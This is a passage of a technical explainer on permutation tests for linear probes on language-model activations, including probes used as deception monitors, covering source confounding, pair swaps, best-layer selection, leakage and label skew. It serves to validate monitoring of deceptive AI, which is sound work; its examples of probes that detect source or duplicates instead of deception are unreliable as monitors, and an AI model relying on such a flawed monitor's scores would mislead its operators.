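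Hardin and colleagues also simulated the effect of ignoring the families. They generated 2,000 datasets of 40 people in which the course had no effect, so a test at the 5% level should have been significant in 5% of them. Half of the people had a relative in the data. When relatives had made the same choice, shuffling individuals gave a false positive rate of 7.2%, compared with 4.5% for the correct shuffle. When relatives had made opposite choices, shuffling individuals gave too few false positives, at 3.4% compared with 5.6% for the correct shuffle. These errors are modest because the families had at most two members. Conversations with dozens of turns could produce much larger errors.

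*Multi-level block permutation* found that block shuffles control false positives even when observations depend strongly on each other, but they unavoidably reduce statistical power because there are fewer ways to shuffle. The loss should be small in large datasets. For probes, adding conversations therefore helps much more than adding turns to existing ones.

Probe scores can be very uncertain when each person, rather than each recording, counts as one example. *A Negative-Control Protocol for Clinical EEG Foundation-Model Benchmarks* (2026), which tested probes on models of brain recordings, averaged each participant's recordings into one vector and then shuffled the labels among participants 100 times. For Alzheimer's patients against healthy controls, the AUROC was 0.860, while the shuffled scores averaged 0.507 with a standard deviation of 0.114. The p-value was 0.0099, the lowest possible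 with 100 shuffles. For Alzheimer's against frontotemporal dementia, the AUROC was 0.670 and the p-value was 0.099, so that score could easily have been luck. Averaging also helps when shuffling labels among whole conversations. If conversations differ in length, shuffling their labels changes how many turns are labeled deceptive, but with one vector per conversation, the number of examples with each label stays fixed.

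### A probe that reads only the source

Keeping conversations whole doesn't help when the sources themselves have different label frequencies. Take 200 unrelated examples from two sources:

- Source A has 90 deceptive examples and 10 honest ones.
- Source B has 10 deceptive examples and 90 honest ones.

Suppose a probe fitted earlier gives every example from A a score of 1 and every example from B a score of 0. It detects the source, perhaps from the prompt's formatting, rather than deception. Its accuracy is 0.90 because it correctly classifies the 90 deceptive examples in A and the 90 honest ones in B.

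The probe's AUROC is also 0.90. The 100 deceptive and 100 honest examples form 10,000 pairs of one deceptive and one honest example. In 8,100 pairs, the deceptive example is from A and the honest one is from B, so the probe ranks them correctly. In 1,800 pairs, both examples are from the same source and tie, and each tie counts as half a correct ranking. In the remaining 100, the probe gets the order wrong. The AUROC is therefore (8,100 + 900)/10,000 = 0.90.

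Shuffling the labels over all 200 examples gives source A 50 deceptive labels on average, with a standard deviation of 3.5. If it receives k of them, the probe's accuracy and AUROC are both k/100. The shuffled scores have a mean of 0.50 and a standard deviation of 0.035, and the real score is 11 standard deviations above that mean, so the probe passes the test easily. The test is correct that the labels aren't independent of the activations, but its result would badly mislead the operator of a deception monitor.

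If the researcher shuffles within sources instead, source A has 90 deceptive labels after every shuffle and source B has 10. The probe gives the same output for every example in a source, so it doesn't matter which of them have the deceptive labels. It scores 0.90 on every shuffle, the same as on the real labels, so p = 1. Refitting the probe wouldn't change this as long as it can detect only the source, because most of A's labels would still be deceptive and the probe would learn the same rule.

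*Using permutations to detect, quantify and correct for confounding in machine learning* (2018) describes this restricted shuffle for any confounder (a variable linked to both the labels and the inputs). Shuffling within each level of the confounder destroys the direct association between labels and inputs but keeps the indirect one that runs through the confounder. In the study's examples, the restricted scores centre away from chance whenever there is confounding, as they do here at 0.90.

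The centre of the restricted scores doesn't measure how much a probe relies on the source. Suppose a second probe ignores the source and detects deception perfectly, so it scores 1.00 with the real labels. After a shuffle within sources, 90% of the examples in A are still labelled deceptive, and the probe still flags 90% of the examples there. The labels and the probe's outputs therefore agree by chance on 0.9 × 0.9 + 0.1 × 0.1 = 82% of the examples. The chance agreement in B is also 82%, so the restricted scores centre on 0.82.

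*Measuring the effects of confounders in medical supervised classification problems* (2019) explains that this happens because such a shuffle is more likely to give the positive label to examples that really are positive. A centre above 0.50 shows that the sources have different label frequencies, but can't by itself show that the probe uses them. The p-value doesn't have this problem. The perfect probe passes because its score of 1.00 is 14 standard deviations above 0.82, while the source-reading probe fails.

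*Using permutations to assess confounding in machine learning applications for digital health* (2018) also maps scores from the restricted distribution to the ordinary one to estimate how well a classifier would do without the confounder. A score at the centre of the restricted distribution should map to the centre of the ordinary one, so the source-reading probe's 0.90 would become about 0.50, which is much less misleading to report. The estimate still depends on the researcher having recorded the right confounder.

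Another option is to keep the global shuffle and change the score. *Excess Separability* (2026), which probes models for signs that they saw benchmark questions during training, subtracts the balanced accuracy of a baseline that uses only nuisance features from the probe's. It takes the largest difference over all layers and recomputes it after every shuffle. In the two-source example, a baseline given only the source would also reach 0.90, so the source-reading probe would have a difference of 0 and fail. This approach can handle nuisance features that are hard to divide into groups. But the global shuffle still breaks the link between labels and source, so the shuffled differences may vary less than they would if that link were kept. I would trust a restricted shuffle more where one is possible.

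Hardin and colleagues report that in multiple regression with independent observations, the choice between several ways of permuting makes little difference to false positives, even when a shuffle wrongly breaks the link between the outcome and a second variable. But regression adjusts for that second variable when it estimates the effect of interest, and a probe's AUROC includes no such adjustment, which is why the choice matters so much in the two-source example.

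A restricted shuffle changes nothing within a source that contains only deceptive examples, because the labels are all the same. If every source contains only one class, as in some real benchmarks, the shuffle can only return the original labels, so every probe gets p = 1, even a perfect one. No shuffle can then separate deception from source, so the researcher has to collect honest and deceptive examples from the same source.

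### Swaps within pairs

Collecting data in pairs, such as an honest and a deceptive answer to the same question, is often the best way to balance topic, prompt and source across the labels. The matching scrambling scheme swaps the two labels within each pair with probability one half. Each pair still has one label of each kind, so the scrambled data stays balanced.

With ten pairs there are 2¹⁰ = 1,024 possible labelings. If a probe scores the deceptive answer higher in nine of the ten pairs, 11 labelings give a result at least that good (one with ten correct pairs and ten with nine), so the p-value is 11/1,024, or about 0.011. With four pairs, even a perfect result has a p-value of 1/16, which isn't significant at the 5% level.

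In *Discriminative Calibration*, Yao and Domke (2023) prove that this kind of test is exact in a closely related setting. They check statistical software by training a classifier to tell true parameter values from the software's estimates. Each simulation produces a batch of related examples, which goes entirely into either the training data or the validation data. They train the classifier once, then shuffle the validation labels within each batch. If the software is right, the p-value is uniform between 0 and 1, so a 5% threshold produces false alarms 5% of the time. This holds for any number of simulations and any classifier, though a poor classifier will miss more errors.

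The same logic applies to a probe fitted on some pairs and tested on others, provided that, under the null hypothesis, either member of a test pair was equally likely to be the deceptive one. But swapping can't remove a difference that all the pairs share. If the deceptive answer is always longer, or only its prompt contains an instruction to lie, a probe that detects length or the instruction will pass.

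### Relabeling scenarios and matching words

Researchers who study language models have started to use restricted and grouped shuffles. Kong and Li (2026), in *Same Evidence, Different Target*, trained linear probes to predict whether a piece of evidence favors a causal claim, challenges it, leaves it unresolved or concerns a different question. Their training set had 144 prompts, eight from each of 18 scenario groups. Prompts in a group describe the same study, so they resemble one another.

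For each permutation, Kong and Li drew a random one-to-one mapping of the four labels for every group. In one group, for example, each "favors" might become "unresolved" and each "unresolved" might become "challenges". Prompts in a group that shared a label before scrambling still shared one afterwards, so the scrambled data kept the grouping that a probe could learn within a scenario. However, the labels no longer had consistent meanings across scenarios.

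The researchers refitted the probe for each of 1,000 permutations of the training labels and scored it on 98 new prompts whose labels were not permuted. In three language models, the real probes had a balanced accuracy of 0.654 to 0.659. No probe fitted to permuted labels did as well, so the p-value was 1/1,001 for each model.

The new prompts formed 49 pairs with identical evidence and different questions, which allowed a check that no relabeling could provide. When Kong and Li gave one of the models only the evidence, the probe still had a balanced accuracy of 0.498, well above the 0.333 it would get by always giving the same answer. But it didn't get both members of any pair right, because it couldn't tell them apart. With the full prompts, the probe got both members right in 21 pairs on the same model.

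Relabeling whole groups works less well with two labels, since each group can only keep its labels or swap them. Eighteen groups would still allow 262,144 relabelings. The two sources in the earlier example would allow only four, so no probe could get a p-value below 0.25. Swapping the labels in an unbalanced group also changes the overall count of each label.

When the nuisance is a property such as word frequency, researchers can group examples into bins by that property and shuffle the labels within each bin. *Learning to Read Out* (He, Shen and colleagues, 2026) trained probes to recognise 35 categories of word, such as nouns for animals, from the vectors in a model's output layer. This layer has one vector for each token in the vocabulary. A probe could succeed just because animal words have a typical length or frequency, so the paper shuffled the labels within bins matched on frequency,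 length, the size of the vector, spacing and type of token.

By step 1,000 of the model's 143,000 training steps, all 35 categories scored above the 95th percentile of their shuffled scores. With only 20 shuffles per category, the smallest possible p-value was 1/21, or about 0.048. This makes the result fairly weak evidence for any one category, but the agreement across categories is more convincing.

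Even so, one of the 35, the category for nouns of relation, had passed for the wrong reason. Many words have several tokens, such as "dog" and "Dog", and 37% of the positive test tokens had a variant in the training data. When He and colleagues kept all variants of a word on the same side of the split, this category's balanced accuracy dropped to 0.500 at every checkpoint. Its 24 tokens came from only 14 words. The binned shuffle couldn't reveal the problem because it moved labels token by token, so "dog" and "Dog" could get different labels. The probe could therefore benefit from recognising variants in the real data, but mostly not in the shuffled data. He and colleagues didn't rerun the shuffles with the stricter split.

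Coarser matching may be enough when a single nuisance variable is the main concern. Gjølbye, Mason and colleagues (2026), in *Vision Transformers Learn Word Meaning from Images Alone*, tested whether image models group pictures of written words by meaning, and shuffled category labels only among words of similar length. Matching on each extra variable makes the bins smaller, and a bin with only one class contributes nothing, as with a source that has only one class.

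### Scrambling the inputs one column at a time

The activations form a table with one row per example and one column per activation. Shuffling each column separately over all the examples breaks the link with the labels, but it also breaks the correlations between columns. The result is close to random numbers with realistic marginal distributions, and it has the weakness that the chemists found in random descriptors.

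Shuffling the words of a text changes the language model's input, so the model has to be run again on every text. If a probe scores as well on the shuffled text as on the original, it probably relies on individual words. A drop is harder to interpret, because models are trained on little text of this kind and their activations may change for reasons unrelated to the property the probe is meant to detect. The comparison also doesn't give an ordinary p-value, because the original word order can't be treated as one of many equally likely orders.

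Ojala and Garriga used two tests. The first is the global label shuffle. The second shuffles each feature column separately within each class, which keeps every feature's link to the label and removes only the dependence between features inside a class. A low p-value in the second test means that the classifier exploited this dependence. In experiments on real and synthetic data, they found that the second test clearly showed whether a classifier does this. They suggest using it to find informative features that could improve a classifier.

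For probes, the result depends on how the researcher fits the weights. A difference-of-means probe sets w to the average activation vector of the deceptive examples minus that of the honest ones. Shuffling a column within a class doesn't change its average for that class, so w stays the same. A logistic probe's weights also depend on how activations vary together, so they may change.

Here is an example with two activations and three examples per class:

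- The deceptive examples are (−2, −3), (1, 0) and (4, 3).
- The honest examples are (−4, −3), (−1, 0) and (2, 3).

Subtracting the second activation from the first gives 1 for every deceptive example and −1 for every honest one. A logistic probe can learn this rule and separate the classes perfectly. The class means are (1, 0) and (−1, 0), so the difference-of-means probe has w = (2, 0) and gives the second activation no weight. It ranks six of the nine deceptive-honest pairs correctly, for an AUROC of 0.67.

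One possible shuffle within the classes gives (−2, 3), (1, −3) and (4, 0) for the deceptive examples and (−4, 0), (−1, 3) and (2, −3) for the honest ones. The difference-of-means probe keeps its weights and AUROC. But the shuffle breaks the relation that the logistic probe depended on, and no linear probe can now separate the classes. The deceptive example has the lower first activation where the second is 3, which would require a negative weight on the first activation, but the higher one where the second is 0, which would require a positive weight.

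Shuffling each activation's column of values within each class leaves the class means unchanged, so if the researcher shuffles only the training data and tests on untouched examples, a difference-of-means probe gets p = 1 however good it is. Shuffling the test data too can raise the probe's score. Suppose 100 activations are near-copies of one another, and each has a deceptive mean 0.2 standard deviations above its honest mean. With bell-shaped distributions, a probe that adds them up has an AUROC of about 0.56, because they all share the same noise. Shuffling the columns within classes makes the noise in each column independent, so it largely averages out and the AUROC rises to about 0.92. Activations in a language model are often strongly correlated, so a high p-value in this test is no reason to reject a monitor. The test is more useful for deciding whether a logistic probe gains anything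 from the way activations vary together.

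## How is a permutation test run on a probe?

Once a researcher has decided which labels may trade places, the rest of a permutation test is a loop around the ordinary fitting code:

1. Fix the statistic before looking at any results. It could be the AUROC at one chosen layer, or the highest AUROC over all layers.
2. Choose the shuffle, so that it respects the sources, pairs or conversations in the data.
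3. Fit the probe with the real labels and score it on examples that played no part in the fitting. Call this score T.
4. Shuffle the labels and repeat every step that used them: selecting activations, choosing the layer and token position, setting the penalty on large weights, fitting the probe and setting its threshold. Score the new probe on held-out data. Do all this R times.
5. Count the shuffles that scored at least as high as T. If there are r of them, p = (r + 1)/(R + 1).

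The formula adds 1 to both numbers because the real labeling is one of the possible labelings. Golland and Fischl used r/R, which can give a p-value of zero. With 20 shuffles, a worthless probe beats all of them about one time in 21, so r/R would give p = 0 for nearly 5% of worthless probes. Jalal-Kamali used the corrected formula from a 2010 paper by the statisticians Belinda Phipson and Gordon Smyth.

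The number of shuffles limits how small the p-value can get and how precise it is:

| Shuffles | Smallest possible p | Standard deviation of the estimate when the true p is 0.05 |
|---|---|---|
| 20 | 1/21 ≈ 0.048 | 0.046 |
| 200 | 1/201 ≈ 0.005 | 0.015 |
| 1,000 | 1/1,001 ≈ 0.001 | 0.007 |

Twenty shuffles are therefore too few for almost any purpose. Two hundred are enough when the real score is far above all the shuffled scores, but 1,000 are better when it is close to them.

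*Feature-Based Time-Series Analysis in R using the theft Package* (Henderson and Fulcher, 2022) describes software that can estimate very small p-values from fewer shuffles by fitting a bell curve to the shuffled scores and reading the p-value from its tail. This is reasonable for a score at a single layer. The highest score over many layers usually has a longer upper tail than a bell curve, so the estimated p-value would tend to be too small.

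### Repeating the choices as well as the fit

Jalal-Kamali's test of the clarification probe is a good model for step 4. The penalty on large weights matters a great deal there because there are far more activations than prompts. He chose the penalty by nested cross-validation, since choosing it by its score on the test examples would have inflated the result. He took the test scores from five outer folds and ran a second round of cross-validation inside each training set to choose the penalty. He reran both rounds after every shuffle, so he tuned the penalty for the shuffled probes the same way as for the real one.

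The threshold also needs to be chosen again after every shuffle. Suppose a researcher has 100 positive and 100 negative test examples and reports accuracy at whichever threshold works best on them. A probe with random scores will then average about 0.54 accuracy, because some threshold always happens to do better than chance. Doing this for each shuffle brings the average shuffled accuracy to about 0.54 too, which makes the comparison fair.

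### The best of many layers

When a researcher reports the best layer, the simplest fair statistic is the highest AUROC:

T = max(AUROC at layer 1, AUROC at layer 2, …, AUROC at the last layer)

After each shuffle, the researcher refits the probe at every layer and again takes the highest AUROC, whichever layer it comes from. Here is an invented example with three layers and, to keep it short, only four shuffles:

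| | Layer 20 | Layer 40 | Layer 60 | Highest |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Real labels | 0.61 | 0.70 | 0.66 | 0.70 |
| Shuffle 1 | 0.48 | 0.55 | 0.57 | 0.57 |
| Shuffle 2 | 0.72 | 0.63 | 0.58 | 0.72 |
| Shuffle 3 | 0.44 | 0.41 | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| Shuffle 4 | 0.53 | 0.49 | 0.46 | 0.53 |

At layer 40 alone, no shuffle reaches 0.70, so p = 1/5. But a researcher who would have reported any of the three layers should also count shuffle 2, which reaches 0.70 at another layer, giving p = 2/5. Each shuffle has to use the same shuffled labels for all layers. Neighbouring layers have similar activations, so their probes tend to score high by chance on the same shuffles. Shuffling separately for each layer would make the best score expected by chance too high.

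The difference between an average layer and the best one can be large. In *Investigating Linear Probe Robustness to Linguistic Register, Medical Specialty, and Corpus Shifts*, Mishra, Abu-Hanna and Calixto (2026) trained linear probes to detect whether an answer to a medical exam question is correct. They used activations from every second layer of four open-weight models with 2 to 8 billion parameters. Each of their 500 questions came with one correct and one wrong answer, in four writing styles: textbook prose, a patient's plain language, a doctor's clinical notes and casual internet writing. They trained the main probes on 400 questions in textbook style.

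When Mishra and colleagues shuffled the training labels and refitted the probes, the AUROC averaged 0.488 over all layers, but it reached 0.622 at the best layer for one model on questions in the patient style. They compare the shuffled scores with 0.71 to 0.77 for the real labels. Those real scores come from the best layers, so they should be compared with the shuffled probes' scores at their best layers, which are still clearly lower.

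The gap is much smaller for the clinical notes, the hardest style. These are the best-layer scores, with the real ones measured on the 100 held-out questions:

| Model | Real labels | Shuffled labels |
|---|---|---|
| Gemma-2-2B | 0.607 | 0.546 |
| Gemma-3-4B | 0.613 | 0.561 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 0.623 | 0.592 |
| Llama-3-8B | 0.681 | 0.612 |

All four real scores look well above 0.488, but Qwen's lead over the shuffled best layers is only 0.031. Mishra and colleagues report only one shuffled score per model and style and no p-values, so it's unclear how often chance alone would reach 0.62. Running a few hundred shuffles, each with the same search over layers, would answer that.

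Jalal-Kamali ran a separate test at each of 20 layers instead of testing the maximum across layers. The Bonferroni correction for 20 tests lowers the 5% threshold to 0.0025, and 200 shuffles can't produce a p-value that small. This hardly matters here, because balanced accuracy stayed between 0.83 and 0.87 from layer 36 to layer 76, so the peak wasn't a chance result at a single layer. Testing the maximum would be essential for a probe that does well at only one or two layers.

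### Subtracting an estimate

In *Excess Separability*, the study of whether models saw benchmark questions in training, Florian Braun found two ways that subtracting a baseline from the probe's score can go wrong.

Braun first considered the probe's largest lead at any layer over the baseline with only nuisance features. In simulations without contamination, this statistic gave false positives 3% of the time when the baseline had 96 features and 99% of the time when it had 1,200. The extra features made the baseline worse at learning how the two sets of questions differed as texts, so its accuracy fell from 0.652 to 0.570 and the probe's lead grew. Shuffling the labels removed the difference between the texts, so the shuffled scores didn't include this artificial lead.

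Braun therefore replaced it with a weighted sum of the probe's accuracies across layers. The weights add up to zero, so a baseline that is the same at every layer cancels out. But differences between texts can also be easier to detect at some layers than at others. To correct for this, Braun took questions the model had not seen, split them into two groups with different surface features, ran the same calculation, and subtracted the result.

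This correction is an estimate that depends on how the unseen questions happen to be split, but the permutation test treated it as a known constant. When Braun re-estimated it with eight random seeds, its standard deviation was 1.30 to 1.56 times that of the shuffled scores, so it was noisier than the chance variation the test was supposed to measure.

Braun tested a model whose developers had deliberately put benchmark questions into its training data. One of four comparisons gave p = 0.0075, the paper's only positive result. After Braun added random noise with the correction's measured variance to the shuffled scores, the p-value rose to 0.0745.

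A rough calculation gives nearly the same answer. On a bell curve, p = 0.0075 corresponds to 2.43 standard deviations. In that comparison, the correction's standard deviation was 1.31 times that of the shuffled scores, so the combined standard deviation is √(1 + 1.31²) = 1.65 times that of the shuffled scores alone. The result is then 2.43/1.65 = 1.47 standard deviations above chance, which gives a p of about 0.07.

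The result was also doubtful because it came from questions the model had seen seven times, while questions it had seen 50 times gave no significant result. A researcher who subtracts an estimated quantity should re-estimate it after every shuffle or, if that is impossible, add its variance as Braun did.

### Refit the probe, or shuffle only the test labels?

A researcher can also leave the probe as it is, shuffle only the labels of the test examples and compute the score again. In *Classification Accuracy as a Proxy for Two Sample Testing*, Ramdas, Singh and Wasserman (2016) compare this with refitting, which means shuffling all the labels and training a new classifier each time. The first method tests whether one particular classifier does better than chance, and refitting tests whether any classifier can be learned that does. They prefer refitting for the general question of whether two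 groups differ, although they call the difference between the methods subtle and don't analyze it formally.

For monitors, whether to refit the probe for each shuffle depends on the claim being tested. An operator about to deploy a finished probe needs to test only that probe, so shuffling the labels of a fresh test set is enough, and it is very fast. A researcher who claims that a model represents deception at some layer is making a claim about what a probe can learn there, and should refit. Refitting is also necessary if the test examples influenced any choice, because that choice can raise a fixed probe's score on the real labels but not on the shuffled ones.

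Cross-validation also requires refitting, because it produces several probes whose training sets overlap. Henderson and Fulcher's software has a fast option that compares shuffled labels with the original ones without using a classifier. They call it a good approximation when all testing is on unseen data, but it can be much too lenient in small studies.

*A Negative-Control Protocol for Clinical EEG Foundation-Model Benchmarks*, a study of brain recordings, shows how much refitting the probe after each shuffle can change the p-value. One of its probes distinguished 36 people with Alzheimer's disease from 23 with frontotemporal dementia, with an AUROC of 0.670. If the 59 scores were fixed, shuffling the labels would give AUROCs with a standard deviation of about 0.08, and 0.670 would have a p-value of roughly 0.015. The study refitted the probe after each shuffle, which gave a standard deviation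 of 0.106 and a p-value of 0.099.

Refitted scores vary more because shuffled labels sometimes line up with a strong pattern in the whole dataset, such as one related to age. The pattern is then in both the training and test folds, so all the probes learn it and benefit from it. Braun found a similar problem with the bootstrap, which estimates uncertainty by resampling the test examples. With the probe held fixed, the bootstrap gave up to 8.7% false positives at a nominal rate of 5%, while shuffling and refitting gave at most 2.5%.

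Some researchers, including Mishra and colleagues, refit the probe on shuffled training labels but score it against the real test labels. This can give a good probe a high p-value. For example, suppose a probe reads a single activation that is high for every deceptive answer and low for every honest one. A probe fitted to shuffled labels gives that activation a positive or negative weight by chance, so its AUROC on the real test labels is 1 about half the time and 0 the rest. The probe fitted to the real labels also has an AUROC of 1. About half of the shuffled probes match it, so its p-value is about 0.5.

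With thousands of activations the effect is weaker, but it still spreads out the shuffled scores when a model represents the property strongly. The effect may explain part of the 0.622 in the medical study. Shuffling the test labels as well avoids the problem. Positive results from shuffling only the training labels remain valid, because the extra spread makes them harder to obtain.

### When the shuffled scores are not centred on chance

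The shuffled scores are also a check on the code. With a global shuffle and proper held-out data, their average AUROC should be close to 0.5. How close depends on their standard deviation divided by the square root of the number of shuffles. In the dementia comparison, 100 shuffles had a mean of 0.517 and a standard deviation of 0.106, so the mean has a standard error of about 0.011 and is compatible with 0.5. A mean of 0.56 would not have been. (A shuffle within sources is an exception, because its centre moves away from 0.5 whenever the sources have different label frequencies.)

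If the scores from shuffled labels centre well above 0.5, information about the test labels has usually leaked into training. *Excess Separability* requires a run with random labels for this reason, and lists standardisation and fold construction as the usual sources of the leak.

Selecting activations before splitting the data is a classic leak. Suppose a researcher has 50 deceptive and 50 honest answers, and 8,192 activations that are unrelated to deception and to one another. The researcher keeps the 20 activations that correlate most strongly with the labels. By chance, their correlations will be around 0.33 in either direction, and a probe that combines all 20 will have an AUROC of about 0.98. This includes the test examples, because they took part in the selection. What the permutation test shows depends on where the selection happens:

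| When the researcher selects activations | AUROC, real labels | Average AUROC, shuffled labels | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Once, using all 100 answers | 0.98 | 0.50 | Tiny p-value for a worthless probe |
| After every shuffle, using all 100 answers | 0.98 | 0.98 | Large p-value, and the centre exposes the leak |
| After every shuffle, using only the training folds | 0.50 | 0.50 | Large p-value, no leak |

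The top row is the dangerous case because its shuffled scores look normal. Shuffled scores centred on 0.5 are therefore reassuring only if the researcher repeated the selection.

Duplicates are harder to notice. Suppose a dataset has 100 texts, half of them labelled deceptive, and each text appears twice with the same label. The researcher randomly assigns 160 of the 200 examples to the training set and the other 40 to the test set. About 80% of the test examples will have a copy in the training set. A probe that only memorises will get all of those right and half of the others, for an accuracy of about 0.90, even if nothing in the activations is related to deception.

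If the researcher shuffles the labels text by text, both copies of a text still share a label. Memorising works as well as before, so the shuffled accuracies centre on 0.90 and the leak is obvious. If the researcher instead shuffles all 200 labels independently, a copy in the training set has the same label as its duplicate in the test set only about half the time. The shuffled accuracies then centre on 0.50, and the real 0.90 looks highly significant. Independent shuffling hides the duplicates, which is how the variants of "dog" went unnoticed in the study of word categories.

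To find such leaks, the researcher needs to know which examples belong together and shuffle their labels as a unit. The EEG study did this with probes tested on 13,170 four-second segments from 65 people, some with Alzheimer's disease and some healthy. After each shuffle, every segment received its participant's new diagnosis. Each person's segments were all in either the training data or the test data, and the shuffled AUROCs averaged 0.503. If one person's segments had been in both, the average would probably have been well above 0.5.

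Shuffled scores can also centre below chance. In leave-one-out cross-validation with 50 positive and 50 negative examples, leaving out a positive example leaves 49 positives and 50 negatives for training. A probe that learns only which label is more common will then predict "negative" and be wrong. The reverse happens when a negative example is left out, so the probe is wrong every time. Splitting a question's correct and incorrect answers between the training and test sets can also push scores below chance, because the two texts are very similar but have opposite labels. Mishra and colleagues kept both answers in the same set.

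Braun also proposes a way to check the test itself. The researcher takes examples that all have the same label, splits them at random into two artificial classes and runs the whole test on them. Over 20 runs with different splits, the p-values should be spread evenly between 0 and 1. If most are small, the code has an error.

### What a thousand shuffles cost

The language model has to process the texts only once, because the activations don't depend on the labels, but new probes have to be fitted for every shuffle. With 80 layers, five folds and 1,000 shuffles, that means 80 × 5 × 1,000 = 400,000 fits, plus 400 for the real labels. At a tenth of a second each, they take about 11 hours. If each fit also includes choosing among five penalties by five-fold cross-validation, there are 26 times as many fits, and the test takes 12 days.

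Even more fits are practical on small datasets. Golland and Fischl ran 10,000 shuffles with 1,000 random splits each, which is 10 million fits for every combination of training and test set size.

For larger datasets, there is a shortcut if the probe uses ridge regression. This method codes the labels as +1 and −1 and chooses the weights w that minimise the squared errors plus a penalty, λ times the sum of the squared weights. If X is the table of training activations and y the list of training labels, the best weights are

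w = (XᵀX + λI)⁻¹Xᵀy

where Xᵀ is X with its rows and columns exchanged and I is the identity matrix. The probe's scores on the test activations Z are then

Zw = Z(XᵀX + λI)⁻¹Xᵀy = H·y

H depends only on the activations and λ, so the researcher can compute it once and multiply it by each shuffled list of labels y. Each product gives exactly the scores that a refitted probe would give.

For example, suppose a probe uses one activation, which is 1 and 2 on two training examples, and λ = 1. The weight is (1·y₁ + 2·y₂)/(1 + 4 + 1). A test example with an activation of 3 scores 3 times the weight, or 0.5·y₁ + 1·y₂, so H = (0.5, 1). With labels of −1 and +1, the score is 0.5. Swapping the labels and using the same H gives −0.5, so the probe doesn't need to be refitted.

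With cross-validation, H has one row and one column per example. Each row is zero except in the columns for the examples used to train on that row's fold. The folds must stay the same across shuffles. If the researcher chooses λ by its score, they must choose it again after every shuffle, which is easy with a separate H for each candidate value.

Braun timed the shortcut on 2,000 examples with 2,048 activations each. Computing H took 6.5 seconds, and each shuffle then took 1.2 milliseconds, or 2.4 seconds for 2,000 shuffles. Refitting the probe for each of those shuffles would take a projected 1.9 hours. At those speeds, 1,000 shuffles at each of 80 layers would take about ten minutes with the shortcut, instead of three days.

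Memory can run out, since the size of H grows with the square of the number of examples. For 3,000 examples, 49 layers and five ways of dividing the data into folds, storing every matrix would take 17.6 GB. Braun's software handles one layer at a time and needs 0.36 GB. A researcher who wants the maximum over layers can also work through the layers one at a time, keeping only the highest AUROC so far for each shuffle.

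Logistic regression, the usual choice for probes, has no such shortcut. Its best weights satisfy

Xᵀ(y − q) = λw

where the labels in y are now 0 and 1, and q contains the probabilities that the probe assigns to the training examples. Those probabilities depend on w through the logistic curve, so no fixed matrix turns labels into weights. The computer has to search for the weights again after every shuffle.

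A researcher could run the permutation test with ridge regression and deploy a logistic probe, but the p-value would then apply to the ridge probe, not the logistic one. Braun expects the two methods to rank layers similarly but lists this as something still to check. A difference-of-means probe is also quick to refit, because it requires only two averages. In Mishra and colleagues' study, it had an average AUROC of 0.724, compared with 0.721 for logistic regression.

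## How do skewed labels inflate a score?

If 95 of 100 answers in a dataset are honest, a probe that calls every answer honest is right 95% of the time without using the activations. A permutation test may miss this, because probes trained on shuffled labels may score below 95%. It therefore helps to know what a probe with no skill would score on each measure.

### What a probe with no skill scores

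Let p be the base rate. Accuracy rewards always choosing the more common class, which is right in a share max(p, 1 − p) of cases. Two other common measures depend on precision, the share of flags that are right. F1 combines precision with recall:

F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall)

Flagging every example gives a precision of p, the share of positives, and a recall of 1, so F1 is 2p/(1 + p). Average precision is the mean of the precisions measured with the threshold set at each positive's score in turn. For a random ranking it is about p.

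| Measure | No-skill value | p = 5% | p = 50% | p = 90% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy (best constant answer) | max(p, 1 − p) | 0.95 | 0.50 | 0.90 |
| F1 (flag everything) | 2p/(1 + p) | 0.10 | 0.67 | 0.95 |
| Average precision (random ranking) | about p | 0.05 | 0.50 | 0.90 |
| AUROC (random ranking) | 0.5 | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.50 |

An F1 of 0.90 is excellent when 5% of the examples are positive, but when 90% are positive, it is worse than the F1 of flagging everything. F1 and average precision also depend on which class the researcher calls positive. If 5% of answers are deceptive and the positive class is switched from "deceptive" to "honest", the F1 of flagging everything rises from 0.10 to 0.97. In small datasets, the average precision of a random ranking is somewhat above the base rate. With 10 positives among 1,010 examples, it averages 0.016, compared with a base rate of 0.010.

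Suppose a probe's flags have nothing to do with the labels and it flags a share q of the examples. Its expected accuracy is

pq + (1 − p)(1 − q)

When the labels are skewed, a probe's average accuracy on shuffled labels is below max(p, 1 − p) unless the probe always gives the more common label. A probe can therefore beat nearly all shuffles and still be less accurate than always giving that label. For example, suppose 50 of 1,000 answers are deceptive, and a probe flags 100 answers, including 25 of the deceptive ones. It is right about those 25 and about 875 honest answers, so its accuracy is 0.90. Shuffling the labels while keeping the flags fixed gives an average accuracy of 0.86, almost ten standard deviations lower, but calling every answer honest gives 0.95.

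This probe has some use, since a quarter of its flags are right, compared with 5% for random flags. Accuracy is a poor measure here, even when the p-value is tiny.

### Why a few positives make AUROC unreliable

AUROC has the same no-skill value at every base rate, but its chance variation depends heavily on how many positives there are. Suppose there are m positives and n negatives, and the probe's scores are fixed and have no ties. Rank all the examples from 1 to m + n. Under the null hypothesis, the positives' ranks are a random draw from this list, and their sum has a variance of mn(m + n + 1)/12. AUROC is this sum minus a constant, divided by the number of pairs, mn. Its variance is therefore

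(m + n + 1)/(12mn)

The table gives the resulting standard deviations, and the score that a worthless probe would exceed 5% of the time if the scores followed a bell curve:

| Positives | Negatives | Standard deviation | Exceeded by chance 5% of the time |
|---|---|---|---|
| 505 | 505 | 0.018 | 0.53 |
| 100 | 1,000 | 0.030 | 0.55 |
| 10 | 1,000 | 0.092 | 0.65 |
| 10 | 100,000 | 0.091 | 0.65 |

The first and third rows both have 1,010 examples, but the standard deviation is five times as large in the third. Once there are many negatives, adding more hardly helps, because the variance is already close to 1/(12m). Someone testing a monitor for a rare behavior therefore needs more examples of that behavior rather than more ordinary text.

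Label shuffling exposes this kind of inflation. Every shuffle keeps the number of positives the same, so the AUROCs from shuffled labels vary as much as the formula predicts, or more if the researcher refits the probe each time. A constant baseline can't expose it, because its AUROC is always 0.5.

### A skewed quantity, and yields that models can't predict

Skew also affects probes that predict a quantity instead of a class. Suppose 95 examples have a value of 0 and 5 have a value of 100. A model that always predicts 0 is exactly right 95% of the time, and its mean absolute error is only 5. But its squared errors add up to 50,000, while the squared deviations from the average of 5 add up to 47,500. Its r² is therefore 1 − 50,000/47,500, or about −0.05.

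A model that always predicts 5 has an r² of 0, but its mean absolute error is 9.5 and it is never exactly right. The median is the best constant prediction for mean absolute error, while the mean is the best for r², so a paper that reports an error measure should give the score of the best constant for that measure.

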